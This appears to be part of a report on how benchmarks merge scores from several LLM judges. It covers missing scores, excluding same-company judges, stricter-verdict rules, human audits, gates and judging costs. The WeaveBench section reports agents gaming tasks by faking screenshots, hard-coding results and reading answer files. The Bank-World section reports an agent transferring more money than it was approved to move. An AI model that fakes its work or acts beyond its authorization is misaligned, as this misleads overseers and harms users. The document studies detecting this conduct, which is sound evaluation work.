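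Small amounts of missing data may matter little, but larger amounts can reverse a close comparison between agents. In Proactivity-Gym, the mean completion score is 0.262 when the two judges are weighted equally and 0.179 when only Qwen's scores are used. If Gemini's score were missing for a fifth of one agent's otherwise typical runs, and only Qwen's score were used for those runs, that agent's mean would fall by about 0.017, enough to place it below an equally good agent with complete scores.

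Leaving out runs with missing scores is safe only if the missing scores are unrelated to quality. Suppose 80 short runs should score 0.8 and 20 long ones should score 0.3, for a mean of 0.70. If the judge returns unusable output for half of the long runs and the evaluator drops them, the mean rises to 0.74, so an agent could look better because its worst runs were hard to judge.

### When judges skip different items

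The same problem can arise when a judge is allowed to abstain. BenchHarness, a system from outside agent evaluation, uses language models to build test questions from existing datasets. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to make 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each. GPT-6.1-Sol and Seed-2.1-Turbo then rated every question from 1 to 5 for format, use of evidence, fit with the intended task and validity of the answer.

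A judge may record a missing score for answer validity if it can't settle a fact the answer depends on. BenchHarness averages the scores each judge gave, then averages the two judges' means with equal weight and multiplies the result by 20. Abstaining is more honest than guessing, but judges are likely to skip the doubtful questions.

Suppose both judges have identical standards, and 190 of 200 questions deserve a 5 while 10 deserve a 2. Judge A scores all 200 and has a mean of 4.85. Judge B skips the 10 that deserve a 2 and has a mean of 5. The published score would be 98.5 out of 100, but it would have been 97.0 if B had scored everything. This 1.5-point difference is large here because BenchHarness's averages on the four dimensions all lie between 98.3 and 99.9.

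Averaging the available scores for each question first would give the right answer here, 97.0, but it can fail in other cases. For example, if every question is equally good, judge A always gives 5, judge B always gives 4, and B skips half the questions at random, the average of the judges' means is 4.5, the same as with complete data. Averaging by question first gives 4.75, because the more lenient judge alone determines the score for half the questions. BenchHarness's method therefore works better when one judge is consistently more lenient, and averaging by question works better when judges skip bad items. Comparing the judges on the questions both scored, and publishing how many each skipped, would help readers see which problem affects the results.

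### Excluding a judge from the same company

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as lawyers, and some of its scores are missing by design. Each model interviews a simulated client for up to 10 turns, then writes a legal memo. The benchmark has 461 cases based on Chinese and US court opinions, and each case has four client styles, from cooperative to withdrawn.

The judges are GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of them scores a model from its own company. A model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google therefore gets the mean of the two remaining scores, while a model from any other company gets the median of all three.

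The two rules can give different results for the same verdicts. If the three judges give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1. If the benchmark excludes one of the judges that gave 1, the mean of the remaining two scores is 0.5, but if it excludes the judge that gave 0, the mean is 1.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the median for full panels because it works like a majority vote, so one unusually strict or lenient judge can't pull the score away from the other two. The median and the majority vote always match on a single yes-or-no item, but they can differ when a score combines several items. Suppose a rubric has three items, and each judge marks a different one as failed. Every judge's score is 0.67, so the median is 0.67, but a majority vote on each item would pass all three and give a score of 1.

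They also compared the two formulas by replacing the median with the mean of the same three scores in 168,383 observations from full panels. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores changed by an average of 0.066 for whether the memo dealt with the required legal issues and 0.061 for whether the model asked the right questions. More than half of the scores on each measure changed by over 0.05, and the largest change was 0.333, the maximum possible.

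This shows that the choice of formula matters, but it doesn't measure the effect of excluding a judge, because every observation in the comparison kept all three judges. A more direct test would be to remove each judge in turn from the models with full panels and measure how far the mean of the other two scores is from the median of all three.

Removing a judge can shift scores even if no judge favors its own company. Suppose three judges always give memos of a certain quality 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80:

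| Who made the lawyer model | Scores counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A company with no judge on the panel | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60 (median) |
| The strict judge's company | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.70 (mean) |
| The middle judge's company | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.65 (mean) |
| The lenient judge's company | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.55 (mean) |

The four memos are equally good, but their scores differ by up to 0.15. The company with the strictest judge benefits most because that judge doesn't score its models.

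Switching from the median of three judges to the mean of two can itself change a score. If each judge independently passes 30% of yes-or-no items, the two-judge mean averages 0.30 and the three-judge median averages 0.22. At a pass rate of 80%, the averages are 0.80 and 0.90. The median therefore lowers low scores and raises high ones, though by less when a score combines several items. Most models in DLawBench score well below 0.5 on legal issues, so the switch would tend to favor models with two judges over those with three.

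### How strong is own-family preference?

Excluding judges from scoring their own model family is worthwhile if their favoritism would distort the scores more than the exclusion does. To measure this favoritism, an evaluator has to separate it from general leniency and from real differences in quality. Suppose judge A gives its own family 0.80 and other models 0.70, while judge B gives the same two groups 0.74 and 0.68. Judge A scores its own family 0.06 higher than B does, and other models 0.02 higher. The estimated preference is the difference, 0.04. If the judges have equal weight, this preference would raise the family's merged score by 0.02, much less than some of the shifts in the table above.

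The recent evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. Xie and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that judges favored models from their own provider, though a small preference is still possible. Their main results are also evidence against a large, general preference. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 models, including itself, and at all four levels of difficulty it scored itself above GPT-5.1 on communication but below it on reasoning.

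BenchHarness gives more reason for concern, because GPT-6.1-Sol built the questions in the main experiments and was also one of their two judges. Xiong and colleagues compared four models as builders on three benchmarks. Questions built by GPT-6.1-Sol averaged 99.6 for fit with the intended task, while those built by the next best builder, a Qwen model, averaged 92.0. GPT-6.1-Sol's ratings count for half of each score, so if a preference for its own questions explained the whole gap, its ratings of the two sets would have to differ by about 15 points. GPT-6.1-Sol may instead be the best builder. Separate averages from the two judges would help settle the question.

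People also reviewed the questions that GPT-6.1-Sol built and found 98.2% of them correct. But they checked the answers with GPT-6.1-Sol's help, so this review was not fully independent of the model either.

Proactivity-Gym hides agents' names from its judges, which removes the most obvious cue to an agent's identity but leaves its writing style. The precaution matters because 15 of the 23 combinations use a Qwen model or one of Google's Gemma models, and so share a developer with one of the judges. DLawBench's rule would exclude that judge, leaving only one for each of those 15.

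### Comparing models with different judges

DLawBench excludes one judge for eight of its 26 models, including the top five. OpenAI models have the three highest legal reasoning scores, and only the Claude and Gemini judges scored them, so the GPT judge's preference for its own family can't explain their lead. The best OpenAI model scored 0.562, against 0.472 for the best model from another company, so a modest difference between panels probably wouldn't change which model ranks first.

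Closer results are less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.440, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 0.435 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.433. The Claude scores are means from two judges and the Qwen score is a median from three. In the full-panel comparison, switching between median and mean changed individual legal-reasoning scores by an average of 0.038. Many of those changes would cancel out over a model's full set of consultations, but a net shift of 0.005 could change the order of these three models.

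Legal experts agreed with the panel on 95.5% of 422 rubric items (kappa = 0.848). This is good evidence that the panel's verdicts are reasonable overall, but it doesn't guarantee that two-judge and three-judge scores are equally strict.

A fairer comparison would use only the judges that scored both models. An evaluator could compare an OpenAI model with Qwen using the Claude and Gemini judges, and compare OpenAI with Anthropic using Gemini alone. This requires no new judging because DLawBench records each judge's scores, but the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on a single judge. An evaluator could also choose judges only from companies whose models are not in the test. The same panel would then score every model, but a benchmark that covers most of the leading developers would have few strong judges left.

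## Settling disagreement without averaging: the stricter verdict or a human audit

When two judges disagree, some designs keep the stricter verdict and others ask a person to decide, rather than averaging the two scores.

### A second judge that can only lower a grade

The WorkRB challenge, an example from outside agent evaluation, tests systems that match sentences from job advertisements to skills. For each sentence, a system ranks nearly 14,000 skills from ESCO, the European Union's list of occupational skills. People had labeled only a few correct skills per sentence, so two LLM judges helped prepare the answer key by grading the other candidates from 0 to 4 (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026, *Grading the Unannotated*).

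The primary judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, answers up to four yes/no questions about each pair of sentence and skill. The first "no" fixes the grade:

1. Does the skill belong to the same broad line of work? If not, the grade is 0.
2. Does the sentence mention or directly imply the activity? If not, the grade is 1.
3. Is the skill at the right level of detail, neither too general nor a minor step? If not, the grade is 2.
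4. Does it mean the same as a skill that people had already labeled correct? The grade is 3 for "no" and 4 for "yes".

For a sentence about design software, for example, "design hair style" gets 0 because it shares only the word "design". "Use ICT systems" gets 2 because it fits thousands of jobs.

For the test data, a secondary judge from another model family, Gemma-4-26B, repeats the last two questions for pairs that passed the first two. A "yes" counts only if both judges give it, so the secondary judge can lower a grade of 3 or 4 but never raise one. It lowered the grades of 6,449 of the 31,557 pairs it re-examined, or 20%. It probably lowered a larger share of the grades it could change, because pairs that failed the primary judge's third question already had a 2 and could not go lower.

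This took about 46,000 extra calls, roughly 1% of the primary judge's total. Fewer than 1% of the test set's approximately 3.7 million pairs reached the secondary judge. When a positive verdict requires both judges to agree, the secondary judge doesn't need to evaluate anything the primary judge has rejected.

A human expert then regraded 280 of the test pairs without seeing the judges' grades. The review counted grades 3 and 4 as the same grade because the expert could not see which skills people had labeled earlier. The expert agreed with 59% of the grades and found 29% too high and 12% too low. Claude Opus 4.8 regraded the same pairs and found 47% too high and 2% too low. The answer key was therefore still too generous after the secondary judge's cuts.

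Opus also reviewed 224 pairs from the validation data, which the primary judge had graded alone, and found much the same pattern. This suggests that the secondary judge did little to make the grading less generous. However, Veys and colleagues had also rewritten the third question for the test data, partly because the old version rejected too many skills, so the looser question may have offset the stricter rule.

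Some of the remaining generosity came from mistakes both judges made. A grade of 3 requires both to accept the skill's level of detail, but the expert gave pairs with that grade an average of 2.22 on a scale with a maximum of 3. The secondary judge also couldn't correct the primary judge's early rejections. The expert gave a higher grade to 15% of the sampled pairs graded 0, and the secondary judge never saw any of them.

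### Keeping the lower of two scores

A similar rule can apply to scores. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticInterpBench, which tests whether agents can work out what the parts of a small neural network do. It has 84 networks with 163 labeled parts. An agent runs experiments on a network, then describes each part and the network's overall task.

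GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compare these descriptions with the correct ones. They score each part's description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and each task description as wrong or correct. The benchmark keeps the lower of the two scores. Khan and colleagues chose this rule because they consider it more harmful to credit a false explanation than to give an incomplete one too little credit. They also wanted to stop either judge from raising the scores of models in its own family.

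The table shows the share of task descriptions that each judge accepted. The average column is a calculation from the two judges' scores.

| Agent's model | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Average | Lower score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

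Taking the stricter verdict instead of averaging doesn't change the ranking, but it lowers the GPT-5.4 agent's score by 0.07 and the Claude agent's by only 0.02, which widens the gap between them from 0.07 to 0.12. Based on these figures, the judges disagreed on about 11 of the GPT-5.4 agent's 84 descriptions and only 4 of the Claude agent's. The rule therefore lowers scores more for agents whose descriptions the judges find hard to classify, even if half of the disputed descriptions are correct.

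Taking the stricter verdict also only partly protects against judges favoring agents from their own model family. A judge can't raise an agent's score by itself, but it can still lower a rival's. Both judges could mark down an agent from a company with no judge on the panel.

For descriptions of individual parts, keeping the lower of the two judges' scores gave results within 0.03 of the GPT judge's scores for all four agents. The Gemini judge usually gave higher scores, so its score was rarely the one kept. Using the GPT judge alone would have produced almost the same results with half the judging.

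Two people scored a sample of the same outputs without knowing which model had produced them. Khan and colleagues then compared the lower of the two human scores with the lower of the two judges' scores. On a sample covering all four agents, Cohen's kappa between these merged scores was 0.76 for parts and 0.80 for tasks. Kappa between a single judge and a single person was 0.63 to 0.78 for parts and 0.73 or 0.74 for tasks. In a larger sample covering only the GPT-5.4 and Claude agents, kappa between the merged scores was 0.75 for parts and 0.86 for tasks.

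This is good evidence that the judges can apply the rubric, but weaker evidence for the lower-score rule, because the human reference uses the same rule. If the two people and the two judges each sometimes miss the merits of a correct description, taking the lower score on each side makes both sets of final labels strict in the same way. A better test would compare the judges with a verdict the two people reached through discussion.

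### The price of strictness

In the earlier example of two independent judges, requiring both to pass a run cut false acceptances from 20% to 4% but raised false rejections from 10% to 19%.

Whether this reduces the total number of errors depends on how often the agent succeeds.

| Successful runs in 100 | Errors with one judge | Errors when both must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 (10 false acceptances, 5 false rejections) | 11.5 (2 and 9.5) |
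| 64 | 13.6 (7.2 and 6.4) | 13.6 (1.4 and 12.2) |
| 90 | 11 (2 and 9) | 17.5 (0.4 and 17.1) |

With these error rates, the rule makes fewer mistakes than one judge only if the agent succeeds on less than 64% of runs. At a 90% success rate, it prevents 1.6 false acceptances and adds 8.1 false rejections, so it is worth using only if a false acceptance does more than five times as much harm as a false rejection. That could be true of an agent that moves money, but probably not of one that drafts emails for someone to check. If the judges tend to make the same errors, the rule would prevent fewer false acceptances and add fewer false rejections.

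Taking the lower of two scores has a similar effect. The lower score equals the average minus half the gap between the judges:

lower score = (S1 + S2) / 2 − |S1 − S2| / 2

Suppose neither judge has an offset, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The average gap between their scores is then 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. On average, the lower score is too low by half that gap, or about 0.56s. If s is 0.10, taking the lower score gives a run that deserves 0.70 about 0.64 on average.

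In this case, keeping the lower of the two scores is no more accurate than using a single judge. The lower score varies less than one judge's score, but it is biased downward. The two effects cancel exactly, so both methods have a typical (root-mean-square) error of s. Averaging the two scores reduces the error to 0.71s.

Using the lower of the two scores protects the evaluator against inflated scores. The lower score is more than s too high only 2.5% of the time, compared with 8% for the average and 16% for a single judge's score.

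If both judges are too generous, however, the downward shift from taking the lower score corrects part of their error. Under the same assumptions, the lower score is more accurate than the average once both judges score more than 0.44s too high. Judges of agents tend to be lenient, so the rule can help. But the size of the correction depends on how noisy the judges are, not on how lenient they are. If an evaluator has enough labeled runs to measure the leniency, subtracting it and then averaging works better.

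### Sending disputes to a person

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked a person to settle disagreements instead of choosing the stricter verdict. The study tests written answers, not agents' actions. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read everyday observations from a world with unfamiliar physics, then had to work out its rules, restate them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations.

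The study used three worlds. In one, force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration (F = mv). Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier objects fall faster. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. Each model tried each world five times, which gives 15 trials per world and 45 verdicts over the three main stages.

A Claude judge and a GPT judge gave separate pass/fail verdicts from the same prompt and criteria. Before collecting any results, Zhang set a rule that if the judges disagreed on more than 25% of verdicts for a world, a person would review every dispute and the human verdict would replace the judges' verdicts. The threshold was meant to allow occasional disagreement over borderline answers but catch a systematic difference between the judges.

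Zhang's code repository for *PhysLit* (dongzhang84) reports rates of 36.67%, 26.67% and 40.00% for the three worlds, so all three had an audit. The table shows which judge the auditor sided with when the judges disagreed about the physics answers.

| World | Disagreement rate | Disputes | Auditor agreed with Claude | Auditor agreed with GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's mechanics | 36.67% | 17 | 3 | 14 |
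| F = mv | 26.67% | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 40.00% | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The more reliable judge changed from one world to the next. The auditor rejected 10 of the GPT judge's 12 disputed verdicts on F = mv, although after the first audit, on Aristotle's mechanics, an evaluator might reasonably have given that judge most of the weight. Over all 47 disputes, the auditor sided with Claude 25 times and with GPT 22 times. Both the physics and the criteria changed between worlds, so either could explain the reversal.

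Decay World also shows how the stricter verdict can be wrong. The task banned the models from using certain physics terms, such as "friction" or "energy". In 16 of the 18 disputes, the GPT judge failed an answer for a faulty reason. It either quoted a banned word that the answer did not contain or objected to a word that was not on the list. A rule requiring both judges to pass an answer would have failed all 16, although the auditor passed at least 10 of them.

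A program could catch most of these mistakes. Zhang notes that a text search would expose invented quotes but not objections to permitted words. Checking each quoted word against the banned list would expose many of those objections, although the program would need to recognize different forms of the same word. The judges would still need to detect answers that use a forbidden idea without naming it.

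Replacing the human auditor with another model worked only when the criteria were clear. dongzhang84 reports that a model asked to settle disputes matched the human verdict in 31 of 32 cases about specific predictions in Decay World. It matched only 29.4% of the time on Aristotle's mechanics, where the criteria needed more interpretation, which is worse than a coin toss.

Human verdicts can be uncertain too. Zhang reports one human decision for each dispute and no measure of how often two people would agree. On AgenticInterpBench, two people agreed closely about the agents' descriptions, but their kappa was only 0.46 when they rated whether the agents' planned experiments were sound. Khan and colleagues left that rating out of the benchmark's official scores. When a criterion is that subjective, one auditor's verdict may settle a dispute without being correct.

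### Errors that never reach the auditor

In the F = mv round, the judges agreed on 33 of the 45 verdicts, so the auditor checked none of these, including any that both judges got wrong.

A low disagreement rate can mean that the judges are making the same mistakes. The table uses the two judges from the earlier calculation, each wrong on 15% of runs, and assumes that half of all runs succeed. It compares independent errors with a case in which each judge repeats half of the other's mistakes.

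| | Independent errors | Half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on which the judges disagree | 25% | 15% |
| Runs on which both are wrong | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Share of one judge's errors that fall in disputes | 83% | 50% |

If the judges' errors are independent and the auditor is always right, reviewing every dispute cuts the error rate from 15% to 2.5%. When the judges share more mistakes, they disagree less often and more errors go undetected. The 25% rule is then less likely to trigger an audit, and two copies of the same judge would almost never trigger one.

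The threshold also means that a single dispute can determine whether an audit is required. A rate of 26.67% corresponds to 12 disputes in 45 verdicts. With 11, the rate would have been 24.4%, and the rule as Zhang's paper states it would not have required an audit of F = mv. The result would then have depended on which judge's verdicts Zhang used. Given how the auditor settled the 12 actual disputes, using GPT's verdicts would have left at least 10 of the 45 wrong, and using Claude's would have left at least 2 wrong.

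The repository describes the trigger slightly differently, as disagreement above 25% in any one stage. Eleven disputes would still trigger that version, because at least one of the three stages would have at least four disputes in 15 verdicts. Nine disputes, three per stage, would trigger neither version.

With only 45 verdicts, chance can also affect whether an audit happens. Two judges who would disagree 30% of the time in the long run have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing 11 or fewer disputes and avoiding the audit. This calculation assumes the verdicts are independent, although verdicts from the same trial are probably related.

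Reviewing every dispute, whatever the rate, would remove this problem. In the F = mv round, the auditor would have reviewed the same 12 disputes. The auditor could also check a random sample of the verdicts on which the judges agreed. Ten such checks could reveal a common mistake that both judges were making, though they would be too few to measure a small error rate precisely.

### How well disagreement predicts error

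When two judges give opposite pass/fail verdicts, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement is less useful for telling which. In the physics study, the Claude judge was wrong in 22 of the 47 disputes and the GPT judge in 25, so each was about equally likely to be wrong in a dispute. Without a review of the verdicts on which the judges agreed, there is no way to calculate what share of their total errors the disputes exposed.

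Differences between numerical scores are harder to interpret, because judges can disagree about how good a successful run is. In *Taming Scylla*, Villmow (2026) had seven configurations of the coding agent Claude Code write a program that prints "Hello, World!". Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 judged one run of each configuration, and the framework averaged their scores.

All seven programs worked, and every judge scored every run at 0.90 or higher, above the pass mark of 0.60. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for any number of judges, was −0.117. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judges disagreed only about small matters, such as whether to deduct points for leftover files. Chance also strongly affects alpha when there are only seven runs with nearly equal scores.

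An evaluator who used a low alpha as a warning would have reviewed seven working programs. Counting how often the judges disagreed on whether a program passed would have flagged none of them. That count can miss important differences in quality, so an evaluator who needs exact scores also has to set a limit on how far apart the judges' scores can be.

### The running cost of extra judges

Each Hello World run took 153 to 207 seconds, and judging accounted for 77% to 86% of that time. The agent took 25 to 41 seconds, while the three judges, run one after another, took 128 to 178. Running the judges at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of calls.

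These percentages come from an unusually short task. If the agent worked for an hour and judging still took 150 seconds, judging would be 4% of the total time. But a longer run gives the judges more to read, so the actual share would probably be higher.

An earlier version of *PhysLit* (dongzhang84, 2026) put the cost of the first round at about $5.76 for 60 calls to the tested models and $8.23 for 120 calls to the judges. Judging made up 59% of the cost, but the whole round cost only about $14. Those figures leave out the auditor's time, which may well have been worth more.

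The cost depends mostly on when the extra judge runs:

| Design | Outputs the extra judges see | Extra judge calls, compared with one judge |
|---|---|---|
| WorkRB | Pairs that passed the first two questions | About 1% |
| AgenticInterpBench | Every description | 100% |
| Parallel physics | Every answer | 100%, plus human audits |
| Scylla | Every run | 200% |

WorkRB's approach saves so much because nearly all of its pairs fail early. An agent evaluation would usually save less. If half the runs are successful, the error rates used above mean that the first judge passes 55% of all runs, so a second judge that checks only those runs adds 55% more calls. If every run passes, as in the Hello World test, the approach saves nothing.

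Villmow also suggests saving money by calling Opus, the most expensive judge, only when Sonnet and Haiku disagree. At the study's prices, Opus costs 15 times as much per token as Haiku and 5 times as much as Sonnet. If the two cheaper judges disagreed on a quarter of runs and all three used the same number of tokens, judging would cost about 59% less than calling all three on every run.

Calling Opus only when the two cheaper judges disagree could miss errors they share. Of the seven Hello World runs, Sonnet gave four a perfect score and Haiku gave five, so they agreed on a perfect score for at least two. The evaluator would not have called Opus on those runs, although Opus never scored a run above 0.96 and Villmow considers the perfect scores too lenient.

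## Requirements that override the average

Taking the stricter verdict helps when two judges assess the same thing. Often the two scores measure different things, and one of them covers a requirement the agent must meet. Suppose a judge gives a run 0.9 for quality, but a check finds that the agent made a payment without the approval it needed, which scores 0. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the merged score is

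0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63

and the run passes a mark of 0.6. In a weighted average, good work in one respect can pay for failure in another. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests of how well people use AI, gives a similar case: a high knowledge score should not make up for granting write access during a read-only task.

Changing the weights solves this only in simple cases. If the check has a weight above 0.4, a run that fails it can't pass overall, however high its quality score, because the remaining weights sum to less than 0.6. But three mandatory requirements would each need a weight above 0.4, which is impossible because the weights must sum to 1.

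Deducting points for faults has the same weakness. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage professional projects, gives each requirement a whole-number weight from 1 to 10 and each fault one from −1 to −10. Meeting two requirements worth 5 points each therefore offsets a fault worth −10.

A credit gate avoids this by taking the requirement out of the average.

### Seven signals and a gate

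Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tried two ways of stopping good scores from hiding a serious fault. Their study covers mathematics problems and factual questions, not agent runs. The first method scores each step of a model's reasoning from 0 to 1 on seven signals:

| Signal | Weight | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical validity | 0.20 | The step doesn't follow from the question and earlier steps |
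| Factual grounding | 0.20 | Retrieved documents contradict the step or don't support it |
| Calibration | 0.10 | The model's confidence doesn't match the strength of the evidence |
| Information gain | 0.15 | The step repeats earlier material or makes no progress |
| Source triangulation | 0.10 | Fewer than three separate sources support the step |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.15 | An altered version of the step seems just as well supported |
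| Minimal sufficiency | 0.10 | The step adds unsupported claims |

If a step scores at least 0.5 on both logic and factual grounding, it gets the weighted average of all seven signals. Otherwise it gets the lower of those two scores.

Suppose a model reasons that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup, that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The last step follows from the one before it but is false. If that step scores 0.95 for logic, 0.10 for factual grounding and 0.80 on each of the other signals, its weighted average is 0.69, which the gate cuts to 0.10.

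However, a single irrelevant document can be enough to let a false step through the gate. The factual score uses the retrieved document most favorable to the step, and a document that neither supports nor contradicts the step gives a score of about 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues used the gated score as part of the reward for training a small model, and it did not help. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, the model trained with all seven signals got 19 right and the one trained without them got 18. Removing factual grounding from both the average and the gate gave 20 correct answers. Leaving out any single signal changed the result by at most one question.

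The researchers conclude that merging the signals into one number discards what made them useful. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out simpler explanations. Training was short, and the average step score could add at most 1 point to the reward, compared with 3 for a correct final answer.

### Limiting what a judge may overrule

The second method applies the gate to the final decision. For each question, Zhang and colleagues fixed four candidate answers and had the same judge, DeepSeek-R1 7B, pick one using the same prompts. They then compared four rules for deciding which answer to return: the first candidate, the majority answer, the judge's choice, and an "evidence-locked" rule.

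On HotpotQA, the evidence-locked rule works as follows:

1. Keep the majority answer by default.
2. If the majority answer doesn't appear word for word in the evidence but the judge's choice does, return the judge's choice.
3. If neither appears but a newly derived answer does, return the new answer.

The judge can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one only when the wrong answer appears in the evidence and the correct one does not. This can happen because the check rejects correct paraphrases and accepts any phrase in the documents, even one that doesn't answer the question.

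The table shows the number of correct answers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The last column is a separate HotpotQA test that the researchers ran once, after finalizing the rule.

| Rule | GSM8K (500) | HotpotQA (300) | Separate test (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 277 | 46 | 4 |
| Majority answer | 279 | 46 | 6 |
| Judge's choice | 284 | 47 | 3 |
| Evidence-locked rule | 291 | 52 | 8 |

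With full control, the judge scored only slightly higher than the majority answer on the two large tests and half as high on the small one. The evidence-locked rule scored highest on all three. On the large tests, its lead over the majority answer is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the judge's choice could be.

In the separate test, the rule replaced the majority answer eight times. Two of the replacements turned a wrong answer into a correct one, and none did the reverse.

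Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to the limit on what the judge may overrule. But the rule also adds new answers from extra model calls, and these account for four of the eight replacements. On GSM8K, the published rule returns a separately derived and checked answer if there is one and the majority answer otherwise, so it never uses the judge's choice. The HotpotQA results are therefore better evidence for restricting a judge, although they also combine the restriction with a second attempt at the question.

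### CAP: gates inside a tree

CAP, a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, applies gates to parts of a task. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, describe how a language model turns each task into a tree of requirements and marks some of them as critical. A judge scores each requirement at the ends of the branches as 0 or 1, checking the agent's claims against the web pages it cites. The scores then move up the tree:

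- If any critical child scores below 1, the parent scores 0.
- If all critical children score 1, the parent gets the average of its non-critical children.
- If there are no non-critical children, the parent scores 1.

Suppose an agent has to find a flight and a hotel, and neither part is critical to the whole task:

| Part | Requirement | Critical? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Costs less than $400 | Yes | 1 |
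| Flight | Airline named | No | 1 |
| Flight | Link given | No | 0 |
| Hotel | Rated above 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Hotel | Price given | No | 1 |
| Hotel | Link given | No | 1 |

The flight part scores 0.5, the average of its two non-critical requirements. The hotel part scores 0 because it fails a critical requirement. The whole task scores 0.25, whereas a plain average of the six requirements would be 0.67.

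The agent keeps its credit for the flight only because the hotel part, which it failed, is not critical. If the flight part were critical, its score of 0.5 would reduce the whole task to 0. The instructions for generating the trees therefore advise making the main steps non-critical.

Xu and colleagues report this score as partial completion, alongside a success rate that counts only tasks on which every requirement passed. Agents rank differently on the two measures. Comet had the highest partial completion, 48%, but a success rate of 6%. Manus had a partial completion of 23% and a success rate of 8%.

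### WeaveBench: zero for cheating

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate against faked work. Its 114 tasks require an agent to use both a graphical desktop and the command line. The judge is also an agent, built on GPT-5.5, and can open the finished files, view screenshots and read the trajectory.

The judge splits each required output into clauses and scores each clause 1 if satisfied, 0.5 if partly satisfied and 0 otherwise. An output that satisfies four of five clauses would normally score 0.80, but if the unsatisfied clause is a "must", the score can't exceed 0.40. The judge also rates the run on eight dimensions, such as tool use and the authenticity of the evidence. The final score is either the average of those dimensions or the correctness of the outputs, whichever is lower. The pass mark is 0.80.

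A run scores zero for cheating, regardless of the other scoring rules, if the judge can quote the evidence word for word from the trajectory and reports a confidence of at least 0.85. The judge looks for nine patterns of cheating, including drawing a fake screenshot, hard-coding a result and reading the answer file.

GPT-5.5's pass rate was 33.3% under the full procedure, but 53.5% when Li and colleagues rescored the runs with a judge that saw only the final outputs and did not look for cheating. Across four GPT models, pass rates were 10.3 to 20.2 percentage points lower under the full procedure. This is strong evidence that judging only the outputs misses a lot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the zero for cheating, because the full judge also had more evidence for every other part of the score.

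The agents had instructions not to fake screenshots, and could submit a note explaining why one was missing. Submitting a note leads to a better average score than cheating, since the other outputs still earn credit, but it makes less difference to the pass rate. If the missing output scores below 0.6, the scoring rules cap the run's score at 0.70, so an honest omission and a detected fake both count as failures. Li and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks give explicit credit for honest omissions.

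### Fixed weights for checks and judges

Other benchmarks combine automatic checks and a judge's score with fixed weights. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates test environments for agents, limits the judge to 55% of the completion score. The stated purpose is to keep most of the score deterministic, but when the judge has the full 55%, the automatic checks count for only 45%. An agent that failed every check could then still score 0.55 if the judge gave it full marks.

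ClawEnvKit also has a safety gate, which sets the whole score to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action or writes a prohibited keyword. *ClawTrack* (2026) uses a similar design:

task score = safety × (0.80 × completion + 0.20 × robustness)

Safety is scored either 0 or 1, and robustness measures how well the agent recovers from tool errors. Excellent work cannot offset a severe safety violation, but failing a requirement unrelated to safety lowers the completion score only by that requirement's share.

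*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, has a broader gate. It scores tasks with several rounds of conversation by averaging the share of automatic checks passed and the weighted share of judged criteria passed, but failing any mandatory requirement sets the result to zero. In one run, an agent transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. All 41 attempts with approval failures like this one scored zero.

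### When the gate is wrong

If the judge wrongly fails a run on one mandatory criterion, the gate sets the run's score to zero. The risk grows with the number of mandatory criteria, because a good run has to pass all of them. The table shows how often a faultless run would get zero if the judge's errors were independent.

| Mandatory criteria | Judge wrongly fails 2% of criteria | Judge wrongly fails 5% |
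|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |

Under a weighted average, each of these errors would cost only the weight of one criterion.

Bank-World provides a hint of this sensitivity. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the same attempts and agreed on 96.4% of the criteria they assessed in the multi-turn tasks. The agent with the highest average reward was Claude Opus 5.5 under the GPT judge but Gemini 4 Argon under the Claude judge. The reversal means little for the ranking, since the gap under the Claude judge was only 0.005, but it shows that two judges can agree on nearly every criterion and still put different agents first when the scores are close.

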